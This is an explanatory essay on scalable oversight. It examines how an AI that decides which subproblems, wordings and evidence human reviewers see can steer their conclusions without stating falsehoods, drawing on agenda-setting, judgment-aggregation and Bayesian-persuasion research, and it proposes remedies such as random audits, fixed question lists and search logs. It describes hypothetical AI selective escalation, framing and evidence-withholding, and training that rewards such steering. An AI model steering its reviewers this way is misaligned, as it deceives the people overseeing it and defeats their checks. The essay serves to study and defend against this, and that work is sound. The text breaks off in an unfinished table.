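# When an AI chooses which subproblems its human reviewers see

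## What it means for an AI to choose what its human reviewers see

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult to check directly. In many proposals, a system breaks a hard question into subproblems, then breaks those into smaller ones, until it reaches pieces that a person or a program can settle in one step. The result is a tree with the original question at the root and the smallest questions as the leaves. Answers to the leaves combine into answers to the questions above them, and so on up to the root.

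In some versions, the AI itself settles most of the subproblems in the tree and escalates the rest, which means sending them to reviewers, people who answer a subproblem or judge an answer to it. If the AI chooses which subproblems to escalate, it influences the result even when every reviewer answers carefully and honestly.

Take an invented case. A foundation asks an AI whether to fund a research plan: a three-year field trial of a salt-tolerant rice, which the researchers will grow at their own station and which they hope coastal farmers will plant. Part of the AI's tree might look like this:

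- Should the foundation fund the trial?
  - Will the trial show whether the rice works?
    - Are there enough plots to detect a difference in yield?
    - Will yields at the station predict yields on coastal farms?
  - Can this team carry it out?
    - Have they run a trial of this size before?
    - Does the budget cover the third year?
  - Could the trial do harm?
    - Could the new rice crossbreed with wild rice nearby?

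Suppose the full tree has 1,000 leaves and the foundation's reviewers have time for twenty. Most of the leaves are dull, such as whether a cited paper contains the figure that the plan takes from it. Suppose also that the plan's one serious weakness is that the station has good drainage and the coastal farms do not, so the foundation would learn very little from a good harvest at the station.

### Amplification and debate

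The arrangement grew out of two proposals from 2018. One is iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer alone. A human expert takes a question, thinks of a useful subquestion, gives it to a copy of the current model, reads the answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times before answering the original question. The expert and the copies together should do a little better than the model by itself, so the model is trained to predict what the team would answer. The improved model then joins the next team. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of a person who splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact.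 To save the expert's time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the expert's subquestions and used it to generate the training data. They added that people might delegate even the choice of a useful subquestion to a very sophisticated model. Their experiments did not test how well people split real questions, because the tasks were five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and a hand-written program played the expert.

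*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, describes the other proposal, a game in which two AI agents argue before a human judge, who picks a winner. In their example, the agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches, the price of flights or alternatives such as Hawaii. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that both models represent the whole tree of arguments internally and follow one path down it until they reach something a person can check. The AIs alone therefore choose what the judge sees, and the safeguard is that each gains by pointing out what the other left out.

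Neither proposal is a finished method. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, says it is unclear whether amplification or debate works for research questions on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some subproblems will still depend on judgment, and experts will disagree about them. The existing schemes also have no good way to recombine answers whose uncertainties are linked, as when ten reassuring studies all depend on one untested assumption.

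### Why people cannot review everything

A tree of subproblems grows quickly. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a non-profit that studied this kind of reasoning, describes a person who has fifteen minutes for a question and can delegate to a hundred quick assistants, each with a hundred assistants of their own. The second layer of such a tree holds 10,000 tasks and the third a million. At fifteen minutes per task, the third layer would take people 250,000 hours. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates, because human time is expensive.

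Reviewers in ordinary software work also face more output than they can examine closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had ordered engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each of them merged. The company reached that target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so the study gives no sign that quality collapsed.

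AI systems already help to ration reviewers' attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 25% of developers used AI to prioritize their attention between changes, and 13% used it to prioritize between whole sets of changes awaiting review. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, decides when to stop and ask, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This is evidence that the systems under review have begun to choose what people look at, but not that they are steering their reviewers.

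### Selection, framing and context

An AI in this position can hold three separate powers, and it can use each of them without stating anything false.

Selection is the choice of which subproblems go to reviewers. The foundation's AI could settle the drainage question itself and truthfully record only that the station meets the usual standard for a controlled trial. It could then send the reviewers twenty questions about the team's record, the budget and the novelty of the rice. The reviewers would correctly find the plan strong on every point, and the foundation would learn that experts had examined twenty parts of the plan and found nothing wrong.

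Framing is the wording, order and answer options of a question. Suppose the AI does send out the drainage question. If it asks "Is the station a suitable site for a controlled trial?", an agronomist will honestly say yes, even though the same agronomist would say no to "Will yields at the station predict yields on coastal farms?" If the answer options are "sound", "sound with minor changes" and "unsound", a reviewer who thinks the trial is well designed but in the wrong place may well settle for the middle one.

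Context is the evidence and background that a reviewer sees along with the question. Suppose the question now has the good wording, about coastal farms, and the AI attaches accurate summaries of two earlier trials in which station yields matched farm yields. It leaves out four other trials in which they didn't match, so a reviewer with ten minutes to spare answers yes.

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which debaters influenced the judge mainly by choosing what it saw. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. They could not lie about a pixel. With an honest debater in the game, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, which illustrates the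 case for debate on a small scale. On the remaining images, a lie won even though every revealed pixel was accurate. The judge's errors on random pixels were scattered across the digits, while the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not point to the blank spot that would have ruled out an 8. If so, a seemingly neutral restriction on what the judge could see determined which lies succeeded.

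In practice, an AI can have some of these powers without having them all. For example, a foundation may write all its own questions but rely on the AI for the background material, or it may pick the twenty leaves it reviews but read them in the AI's words.

### Thirty wrong answers in a thousand

Suppose good reviewers would answer 970 of the 1,000 leaves correctly and 30 incorrectly, an error rate of 3%. In a random draw of twenty leaves, the expected number of wrong answers is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, and the chance of none is 54%. All twenty answers would be wrong in about one in 10³⁴ draws.

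A system that can predict which thirty leaves the reviewers will get wrong can send them twenty of those and get a wrong answer every time. Even a crude detector can raise the error rate sharply. If it flags thirty leaves and the reviewers would get only fifteen of them wrong, twenty leaves taken from those thirty will produce ten wrong answers on average. The reviewers' error rate then rises from 3% to 50% on the leaves the foundation is relying on them to check, even though they are still 97% accurate across the full thousand.

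An AI can steer reviewers toward questions they will get wrong only if their errors are predictable. If the errors were slips of attention that could happen on any question, the AI could not pick those questions out, and reviewers would do no worse on twenty questions it chose than on twenty random ones. The problem is systematic human error, the mistakes that people reliably make on a certain kind of question. Second and third opinions do not help much, since other reviewers are prone to the same mistakes. In formal models of debate, the mix of questions that people see is called the induced distribution. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that this mix can differ greatly from the one on which reviewers were reliable.

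An AI can steer the review without any reviewer making a mistake. Suppose a reviewer would correctly find fault with the plan on 50 of the thousand leaves. A random sample of 20 leaves will include at least one of those 50 about 64% of the time. If the AI picks 20 leaves to avoid them, the reviewers will see none of the faults, and every answer they give will still be correct.

### Steering on purpose and steering by training

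An AI could do this deliberately. Bowkis and colleagues call an agent scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming assessor that wanted the rice trial funded would hold back the drainage question for that reason.

Their own argument does not assume scheming, which makes it more uncomfortable. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers. This is harmless where they judge well, but where they judge badly, training removes the errors they catch and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to notice.

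The same reasoning applies to the choice of questions. Suppose the foundation trains its AI on several hundred past plans and scores it by how content the reviewers were with the final assessment. At first, the AI chooses which questions to escalate more or less at random. If it happens to send an awkward question, the reviewers argue, the assessment looks shaky and the score is low, whereas if it sends twenty easy ones, everybody agrees and the score is high. Training strengthens whatever behavior came before the high scores. After enough rounds the AI sends easy questions, and it need not have any wish to get a bad plan past anyone.

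That is a reason to want remedies that do not depend on the AI's motive. If a lottery picks the twenty leaves, the drainage question has a one in fifty chance of reaching a reviewer, whether the AI withheld it on purpose or out of habit. Those are poor odds for catching a single fatal flaw. Motive may still matter afterwards, because an AI that steers reviewers on purpose can look for a way around the lottery once it learns of it. If the AI is only following a trained habit, it won't plan around the lottery, and the foundation could use what the lottery turns up to train the habit away.

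### Why let the AI choose at all

The legitimate reason for an AI to choose what its human reviewers see is to direct their time to where it helps most. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided the review of a paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of its evidence, had a language model score all ten, and asked which aspects were also worth a human opinion. The model could not do the job alone. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected.

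In its simplest form, Tan and colleagues' rule gives each aspect *j* a value of β*ⱼ*² × Var(*Hⱼ*). Here *Hⱼ* is the part of the human judgment on that aspect that the AI's scores don't predict, Var(*Hⱼ*) is how much it varies from paper to paper, and β*ⱼ* is how strongly it affects the paper's final score. An aspect is worth a reviewer's time if people know something about it that the AI doesn't and that knowledge affects the final score. Predictions of the average reviewer score missed by 0.475 points on a ten-point scale when they combined the AI's scores with human opinions on the best three aspects, compared with 0.481 when they used human opinions on all ten aspects without the AI. Choosing two or three aspects at random increased the error by 0.08 to 0.17 points. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, since they had no live reviewers and used a language model to extract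 the human opinions from old reviews.

Two results are reasons against leaving the choice to the system. First, the rule picked the same three aspects for every paper (evidence, originality and significance), so a fixed list that a person could have written beforehand did exactly as well. Second, the rule never picked ethics, so human reviewers weren't shown an entire category of objection, even though nobody had set out to hide it. A rule that looks for variation misses concerns that people seldom raise, and only 1.6% to 3.8% of the old reviews discussed ethics.

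Researchers have proposed three main remedies. Random audits select some cases for review by chance, with probabilities that the AI does not set. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), by Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, proposes one such scheme, which reviews every decision with a low confidence score and spot-checks the rest. Independent framing has someone other than the AI word the questions. Human-chosen samples let people decide which parts of the subproblem tree to open.

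None of these by itself removes the AI's control over the background material. Tan and colleagues come closest by advising that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's reasoning. They also recommend random full reviews and a list of protected aspects that people always judge, whatever the rule selects. Protecting ethics added one question per paper and changed the accuracy of the predictions by at most 0.0071 points.

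## Choosing the questions: a flying club, a panel of three and an AI assistant

In the rice example, the AI got its way by withholding the one question that would have led the reviewers to reject the plan. It may not need to withhold anything so damaging. Economists and political scientists have long studied agendas, meaning the questions a group votes on and their order. They found that whoever sets the agenda can often determine the result, even when everyone votes honestly.

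### The flying club

In the 1970s, a large flying club had to decide which aircraft to keep for its members. Plott and Levine (1978), both members, report in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, that people held strong and conflicting views about those, and that the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, adds that the meeting's agenda was designed to lead the club to the fleet one member liked best, and that nobody else knew this. The club used the agenda and chose that fleet.

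A simplified, invented club shows how this can work. Its 100 members are choosing between three fleets:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | All small planes | Mixed | All large planes |
| 35 | All large planes | Mixed | All small planes |
| 25 | Mixed | All small planes | All large planes |

In two-way votes, the mixed fleet would beat the all-small fleet by 60 to 40 and the all-large fleet by 65 to 35. If the chair first asks whether all the planes should be the same size, and members answer according to their favourite fleet, they say yes by 75 to 25. This eliminates the mixed fleet, and members then choose small planes over large ones by 65 to 35. The club ends up with a fleet that 60 of its members like less than the mixed one. If the chair had first asked whether the club should own any large planes, members would have said yes by 60 to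 40. They would then have voted by 65 to 35 to own some small planes too, giving the club the mixed fleet.

The real club's vote proves little by itself. The theory behind the agenda was untested, nobody knew most of the members' preferences, and the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Plott thinks nobody can ever establish whether the agenda caused the result. He and Levine therefore tested the idea in laboratory experiments, published in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977).

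The experimenters based the participants' preferences on a questionnaire circulated in the club after the vote, but changed them in ways that made the agenda somewhat less likely to succeed. Participants voted on a smaller set of options, labelled only with letters so that feelings about aeroplanes would not affect their votes. The experimenters paid each person according to which option the group chose, and each person knew only their own payments. The first agenda had the same mathematical form as the club's. When the experimenters changed the agenda and left the payments alone, the groups made different choices. Plott says there is little doubt about that result. Applying it to the club requires assuming that the members' preferences were close to those in the laboratory and that the members turned preferences into votes as the participants did.

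Plott and Levine claimed only that control of the agenda is enough "within a range of circumstances", and they did not know the limits of that range. Participants in their first experiments could hardly talk to one another, and the agenda might have less influence on people who can talk, since they might work out where the questions are leading. Cohen, Levine and Plott ran further experiments for *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) in a setting designed to encourage discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in what the groups chose.

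Strategic voting may also limit an agenda setter's influence. In the invented club, the 35 members who want large planes get their worst outcome under the first agenda. If they foresaw this, they would vote against planes of a single size, and the mixed fleet would win. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), much of the earlier theory held that an agenda setter has nearly dictatorial influence over honest voters and far less over strategic ones. But that theory considered only one type of agenda. Agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters, when all the types that parliaments commonly use are considered.

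Reviewers who each receive one leaf of an AI's tree cannot protect themselves this way, because they don't know what the AI will ask next or how it will combine the answers. The foundation wouldn't want them to vote strategically anyway. It wants an agronomist's honest opinion about the number of plots, and an answer calculated to defeat the plan would be useless.

### The panel of three

The AI can also change the result without changing the order of the questions, by choosing whether to ask about the whole or about its parts. Suppose everyone agrees that the rice trial is informative only if two things are true: there are enough plots to detect a difference in yield (P), and yields at the station will predict yields on coastal farms (Q). Three reviewers hold these views:

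| | P: enough plots? | Q: station predicts farms? | P and Q: informative trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the AI escalates P and Q separately, the panel accepts each by two votes to one. The AI can then truthfully report that a majority of experts supported each claim and that the conclusion follows. If it instead escalates the combined question, the panel rejects it by two votes to one. Each reviewer is consistent and holds the same views in both cases, so the result depends on which questions the panel is given.

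List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges with the views in the table would find the defendant liable if they voted on the two issues, but not liable if they voted on the verdict. List and Pettit also describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different condition, so every condition passes two to one even though all three oppose the sacrifice.

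An AI can widen this gap by dividing the question more finely. Suppose twenty reviewers have each found one fatal flaw, all in different parts of the rice plan, and the AI asks the whole panel to vote on each of the twenty parts. Every part passes by 19 votes to 1, even though every reviewer believes the foundation should refuse the money. A report of these votes would be accurate but would make the plan appear to have overwhelming support.

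The foundation may sometimes have good reason to ask about the parts instead of the whole. Suppose each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of being right about P and an 80% chance of being right about Q, with all errors independent. If both claims are true, majority votes on the separate questions correctly approve the trial 80% of the time. A vote on the combined question does so only 70% of the time, because one mistake about either part is enough to make a reviewer say no. If only one claim is true, the separate votes wrongly approve the trial 9% of the time, compared with 7% for the combined vote. Asking about the parts is therefore better for recognizing good plans but slightly worse for stopping bad ones. The foundation could reasonably prefer either method, but it should decide before the AI has seen the plan, because the AI could otherwise favor approval by asking about the parts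 or rejection by asking about the whole.

An agenda setter can even substitute questions that don't look like parts of the original. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives an example in which the chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. The chair instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would make prices rise. On a board of three, one member says yes to both. Another expects no growth but agrees that growth would raise prices, and the third expects growth but denies that it would raise prices. Both questions get a yes by two votes to one, and together those answers imply that prices will rise.

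Checking that the new questions cover the same ground as the old ones may not catch this, as an example in *Judgment aggregation* (Dietrich, 2006) suggests. A cabinet has three camps of equal size. One believes that the country can afford a budget deficit and should spend more on education, one accepts the deficit but opposes the spending, and one rejects both. If the cabinet votes directly on the deficit and the spending, two thirds of the ministers oppose the spending. Suppose it instead votes on whether the country can afford a deficit, and then on whether education spending should rise if, and only if, it can. The first statement passes with two thirds of the votes. The second does too, because the camp that rejects both the deficit and the spending can consistently join the first camp in accepting it. Together the two results commit the cabinet to the spending. Both pairs of questions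 settle the same matters, since consistent answers to one pair fix the answers to the other, so an auditor looking for missing topics would find none.

A better voting rule cannot solve the problem completely. Dietrich requires two properties of a voting rule. First, the group's answer to a question should depend only on its members' answers to that question, so adding or removing other questions cannot change it. Second, if every member's answers imply some conclusion, the group's answers should imply it too, even if nobody asked about it directly. He proves that for almost every set of questions, the only rules that have both properties and give consistent answers whatever the members believe are dictatorships, in which the group's answers are those of one fixed person. The exceptions are sets of one or two questions, and nested sets such as whether prices will rise by at most 1%, at most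 2% and so on.

An agenda setter cannot get just anything past a panel, though. *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) studies a chair who can bundle several issues together for voting. In this model, if every judge agrees with the chair on each issue with a probability of at least one half, there is almost always a set of bundles that wins approval for all of the chair's opinions, and the chair can find it efficiently. Even an evenly divided panel can therefore appear to endorse everything. If the probability is below one half, the chair cannot force through an opinion on even one issue. Each of the twenty reviewers who opposed the rice trial accepted nineteen of its twenty parts, so they were not a panel that mostly disagreed.

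### The assistant that asks before it answers

An AI assistant can set an agenda for one person at a time. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes someone who asks an assistant to recommend a restaurant. The assistant responds by asking whether they want meat or fish, whether they want somewhere elegant or informal, and how much they want to spend. Banchio argues that the most important choice is which questions to ask and in what order, and that the assistant makes it before the person answers.

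The article draws on *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026), a theoretical paper by researchers at Bocconi, Stanford and Reddit. In the paper's model, the assistant knows how much it gains from each option but not how much the user would value it. The user doesn't know her own values at the start either. Each question divides the remaining options into groups. The user learns the average value to her of each group, chooses the group with the highest average, and gets another question about the options in it, until one option is left.

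Suppose a user would value five restaurants at 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the assistant earns most from the one she values at 5. It asks whether she would like that restaurant or something else. The others are worth 3.75 to her on average, so she accepts the assistant's suggestion and never hears about the restaurant she would value at 10. If the assistant had shared her interests, it could have asked the same question about the best restaurant and found it for her in one step.

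Banchio and colleagues prove that an assistant that knew the user's tastes could lead her to any option worth at least the average of all the options, which is 4 in this example. It could not lead her to anything worse, because she picks the better group each time, so the average value of what remains never falls. For the same reason, at least one of the groups she sees after each choice is as good as any she turned down, so she never regrets an answer and has no reason to suspect from the conversation that she has missed something.

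An assistant that doesn't know the user's tastes has a harder task. Banchio and colleagues calculate the fraction of an all-knowing assistant's earnings that it can guarantee in the worst case. If it always makes its suggestions in the same order, this fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero. If it randomizes the order in the best way, the fraction is at least 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of options. This randomness benefits the assistant, unlike the randomness of an audit. The best way makes *p* + (1 − *p*) × π*ₘᵢₙ*/π the same for every option the assistant might suggest first, where *p* is the chance that it suggests that option first, π is its gain from that option and π*ₘᵢₙ* is its gain from the least profitable one. With three options that earn it 10, 5 and 1, it should open with the most profitable one 53% of the time and the next one 47% of the time, which guarantees it 58%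 of the all-knowing assistant's earnings.

So far the assistant has had to place every option in one of the groups. If it can hide options and the user knows nothing about the hidden ones, it does best by showing her only its own favourite. But if she can see the average value of the hidden options and will leave whenever that average is better than everything on display, the assistant does best by hiding nothing. The same is true if she has some other alternative whose value the assistant doesn't know, because showing less makes her more likely to leave.

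The paper is explicitly theoretical and makes no policy claims. It also concerns users choosing what they like rather than reviewers judging what is true. Even so, its results on hidden options fit reviewers uncomfortably well, because someone who receives a single leaf of the tree usually knows nothing about the leaves the AI kept back and cannot take the decision elsewhere.

### Would people notice?

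Experiments with shoppers suggest that many people would not notice an AI steering them like this. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversational AI. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine gave those books better placement, people chose one 22.4% of the time, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When the AI promoted them in conversation, people chose one 61.2% of the time, and the vast majority of participants did not detect any steering. Werner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a shopping assistant that subtly favoured one of two products, in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*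 (2024), although the purchases in their experiment were hypothetical.

These experiments cannot show how much of the effect came from the choice of questions, because the assistants could also influence people by what they said about the products. Someone picking a book is also probably less alert than an expert reviewing a research plan. But alertness may not be enough. ProMarket describes AI recommendations that raised shoppers' spending through what people saw and how it was presented, without false claims they could have caught, and users found the advice helpful overall.

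Reviewers can miss an omitted question more easily than a badly worded one, because to notice the omission they need to know what else the AI could have asked. The flying club's members were better placed to do this than most reviewers would be, since they had strong opinions about the fleet and took part in the whole vote. In an AI's tree, one person may answer the question about plots and another the question about the budget, and neither may learn that there was a question about drainage.

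The objection is stronger when reviewers see the final decision. If the foundation told its twenty reviewers that it was about to fund the rice trial based on their answers, all twenty would protest. Showing reviewers the decision takes very little effort and reveals cases where they already believe the conclusion is wrong. It doesn't help if they would have changed their minds only after considering a question that the AI never raised.

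### Fixing the division, or asking at both levels

One remedy is for people to decide how to divide a question before the AI knows anything about the case. The foundation could write down the questions it will ask about every field trial, their order, and the rule for combining the answers. The AI could then no longer switch between asking about the parts and asking about the whole to get a particular answer.

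Dietrich gives formal support for this kind of procedure. He designates some statements as premises, has the group decide each premise separately, and derives everything else from the results. He proves that such a procedure is possible if the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of yes and no answers is consistent. P and Q meet that condition, but adding "P and Q" as a third premise violates it, because anyone who accepts the first two must accept the third. A panel that votes on all three can therefore contradict itself.

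A fixed division transfers power over the agenda from the AI to whoever writes the division, and the flying club shows that people can abuse that power too. The foundation should therefore publish the list of questions and have several people with different interests agree to it. A more serious problem is that a fixed list may not suit an unusual case. If the foundation fixes its standard questions for field trials and they don't include whether the station resembles the farms, nobody will ask. Letting the AI add questions, but not remove or replace any, would keep some of its usefulness. The AI would still control the questions further down the tree. It would also control the evidence that reviewers see and any ambiguity in the wording, unless people take charge of those too.

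The other remedy is to ask at both levels and compare the answers. In the panel of three, the foundation would ask about P, Q and "P and Q", discover that the majorities conflict, and then have to find out why. The comparison does not show which answer is wrong because, as List and Pettit point out, a group can restore consistency by giving up its view on either a premise or the conclusion. But the reviewers can now make that choice openly, instead of the AI making it for them by deciding what to ask.

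If the same people answer all the parts, the foundation can run much of this check without asking anything more, by keeping each person's answers together instead of reporting a majority for each question. Reviewer 2 accepted P and rejected Q, so the foundation can work out that she would reject the combination. If the AI sends P to one group of reviewers and Q to another, the foundation loses this information, which is a reason not to let the AI decide who answers what.

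Asking at both levels takes a lot of time in a large tree. If every question splits into three, a tree with about 1,000 leaves has about 500 questions above them, and the foundation's reviewers have time for only twenty answers altogether. They could compare the levels at only a few points. Someone other than the AI should choose those points, since the AI could pick places where the answers agree. The comparison also works best low in the tree, because questions near the top may be too large for anyone to answer directly. Even where the levels agree, the reviewers may have missed the same problem at both. If nobody has thought about drainage, for example, they may approve the parts of the rice trial and then approve the whole.

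## Choosing the evidence: advisers who know more than the judge

Even if a foundation writes its own questions and asks them at two levels of the tree, its reviewers still have to answer from the material in front of them. If the AI ran the tests, searched the literature and wrote the summaries, it chose that material. Economists have studied this position too. In their best-known example, an adviser gains a great deal by choosing which evidence to gather, even though the judge reasons perfectly, knows what the adviser wants and hears every result.

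### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting the innocent is as bad as acquitting the guilty, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witness. He must then by law report the full results, whatever they are.

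A judge knows that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, but not which ones. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, she acquits all of them, because each is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to all 30 guilty defendants and to 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is 30 of the 70. Each of these 60 defendants is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. The assumption would be unnecessary if the investigation pointed to slightly fewer innocent defendants.) She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of the defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

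The prosecutor cannot win convictions in more than 60% of cases. Whatever he investigates, the judge's beliefs about guilt must average out at the 30% she started with. She convicts only when she is at least 50% sure of guilt, so the conviction rate can be at most 0.3/0.5 = 60%. He reaches that limit because she is exactly 50% sure of guilt when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits, which gives the required average of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

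The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Without any investigation, she would have acquitted everyone and also been correct in 70 cases. If she could commit in advance to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 90%, the prosecutor could get at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of defendants convicted, and his best investigation would lead her to decide about 97 of 100 cases correctly. A high bar therefore protects her, at least where conclusive evidence is available. Where even the best test is noisy, it would also stop good cases.

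The rice trial is the same kind of investigation as the prosecutor's. A variety that thrives on badly drained coastal farms will presumably also thrive at a well-drained station, so good varieties pass, but so do some that would fail on the farms. An AI trying to get plans funded could recommend station trials every time and still report every harvest honestly.

The example depends on what economists call a commitment assumption. The judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose, and the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this as a fair approximation of some real settings. For example, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the major biomedical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor would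 gain nothing from being allowed to hide results, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify what he shows her.

They also prove that no other rules of communication would let him gain more. So 60% is the highest conviction rate he can get from a judge who understands the investigation. If she wrongly believed that it always found the truth, the prosecutor could choose one that implicated everyone, and she would convict all 100. A reviewer who doesn't know that station trials are lenient can be misled in the same way.

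### When silence counts against the adviser

In 1981, two other economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately studied a different adviser, who already has the evidence and cannot lie about it but may withhold it. Their result is much more reassuring, because a sceptical enough judge learns the whole truth.

Suppose an AI has tested a variety of rice and holds a score from 1 to 10, which it can show or hide but not fake. It wants the reviewer to think as highly of the rice as possible. An AI with a 10 will show it, so a reviewer who sees no score can rule out a 10. An AI with a 9 then does better to show its score than to let her assume something lower. The same reasoning applies to an AI with an 8, and so on down to a 1, where the AI has nothing to gain either way. The reviewer can therefore correctly treat silence as the worst possible score.

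She can reason this way only if she knows that there is a score. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone has compared yields at the station with yields on coastal farms, and that such a comparison would be equally likely to support the plan or count against it. The AI shows favourable comparisons and hides unfavourable ones. In 100 such cases, 80 have no comparison, 10 have a favourable one that she sees, and 10 have an unfavourable one that she doesn't. If the AI shows her no comparison, the chance that it is hiding one is 10 in 90, or about 11%, which is hardly enough reason to reject the plan. If it has never occurred to her that drainage matters, she won't notice that the AI hasn't mentioned it.

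The agronomist was in this position when the AI gave her summaries of two favourable trials and left out four unfavourable ones. If she had known there were six trials, she would have asked for the rest. The foundation could give her that knowledge by following the medical journals' example and keeping a log, outside the AI's control, of every search and test the AI begins. A reviewer who reads that the AI found six trials and summarized two can count the omission against it.

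A log has two weaknesses. An AI that runs thousands of searches will produce a log too long for anyone to read closely. A log also doesn't protect the judge from the prosecutor's method, because the prosecutor hides nothing. The judge needs to know how often his kind of investigation clears the innocent, which is a fact about the test and won't appear in any list of results.

### How well language models play these games

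*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) turned Kamenica and Gentzkow's model into a test. One language model, the sender, tried to persuade another, the receiver, of a claim taken from collections of human debates. The receiver gave its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Across 475 cases, the best sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved a small Llama model by an average of 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o moved it by 0.06 and 0.62 points. Both senders were far more persuasive when they could see the receiver's reaction and choose what to say next, which is a reason to be wary of letting an AI answer a reviewer's follow-up questions unsupervised.

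Cheng and You also trained a much smaller sender by rewarding it whenever the receiver moved toward its position. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Against a Mistral model that was not used in training, the gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67, so what the sender learned was not limited to one receiver. A foundation that scores its AI by how satisfied its reviewers are would be setting up similar training.

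These numbers depend heavily on the receiver. With one message, DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama model by 0.23 points and the Mistral model by 1.48. The receivers were all language models, but 45 human participants reviewed 149 of the conversations and generally found the shifts reasonable. The senders also wrote freely, so the results reflect both their choice of evidence and their rhetoric.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, came closer to isolating that choice. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to pick proposal A out of three. Each proposal affects three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, and the target knows only five. The researchers arranged the facts so that the target starts out preferring C, would prefer B if it knew everything, and would prefer A if it learned only two particular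 facts. The persuader therefore loses if it reveals everything or nothing. In one game about AI policy, the target likes fast development and safety. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, without revealing the merits of B.

The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. In some games they could see what the target knew and valued, and in others they had to ask. The target was first a computer program that answered questions truthfully and responded only to facts, then a person playing a role with assigned values, and finally a person acting on their own values. The table shows the share of games in which the target ended up choosing A.

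| Target | o3, told about the target | o3, not told | People, told | People, not told |
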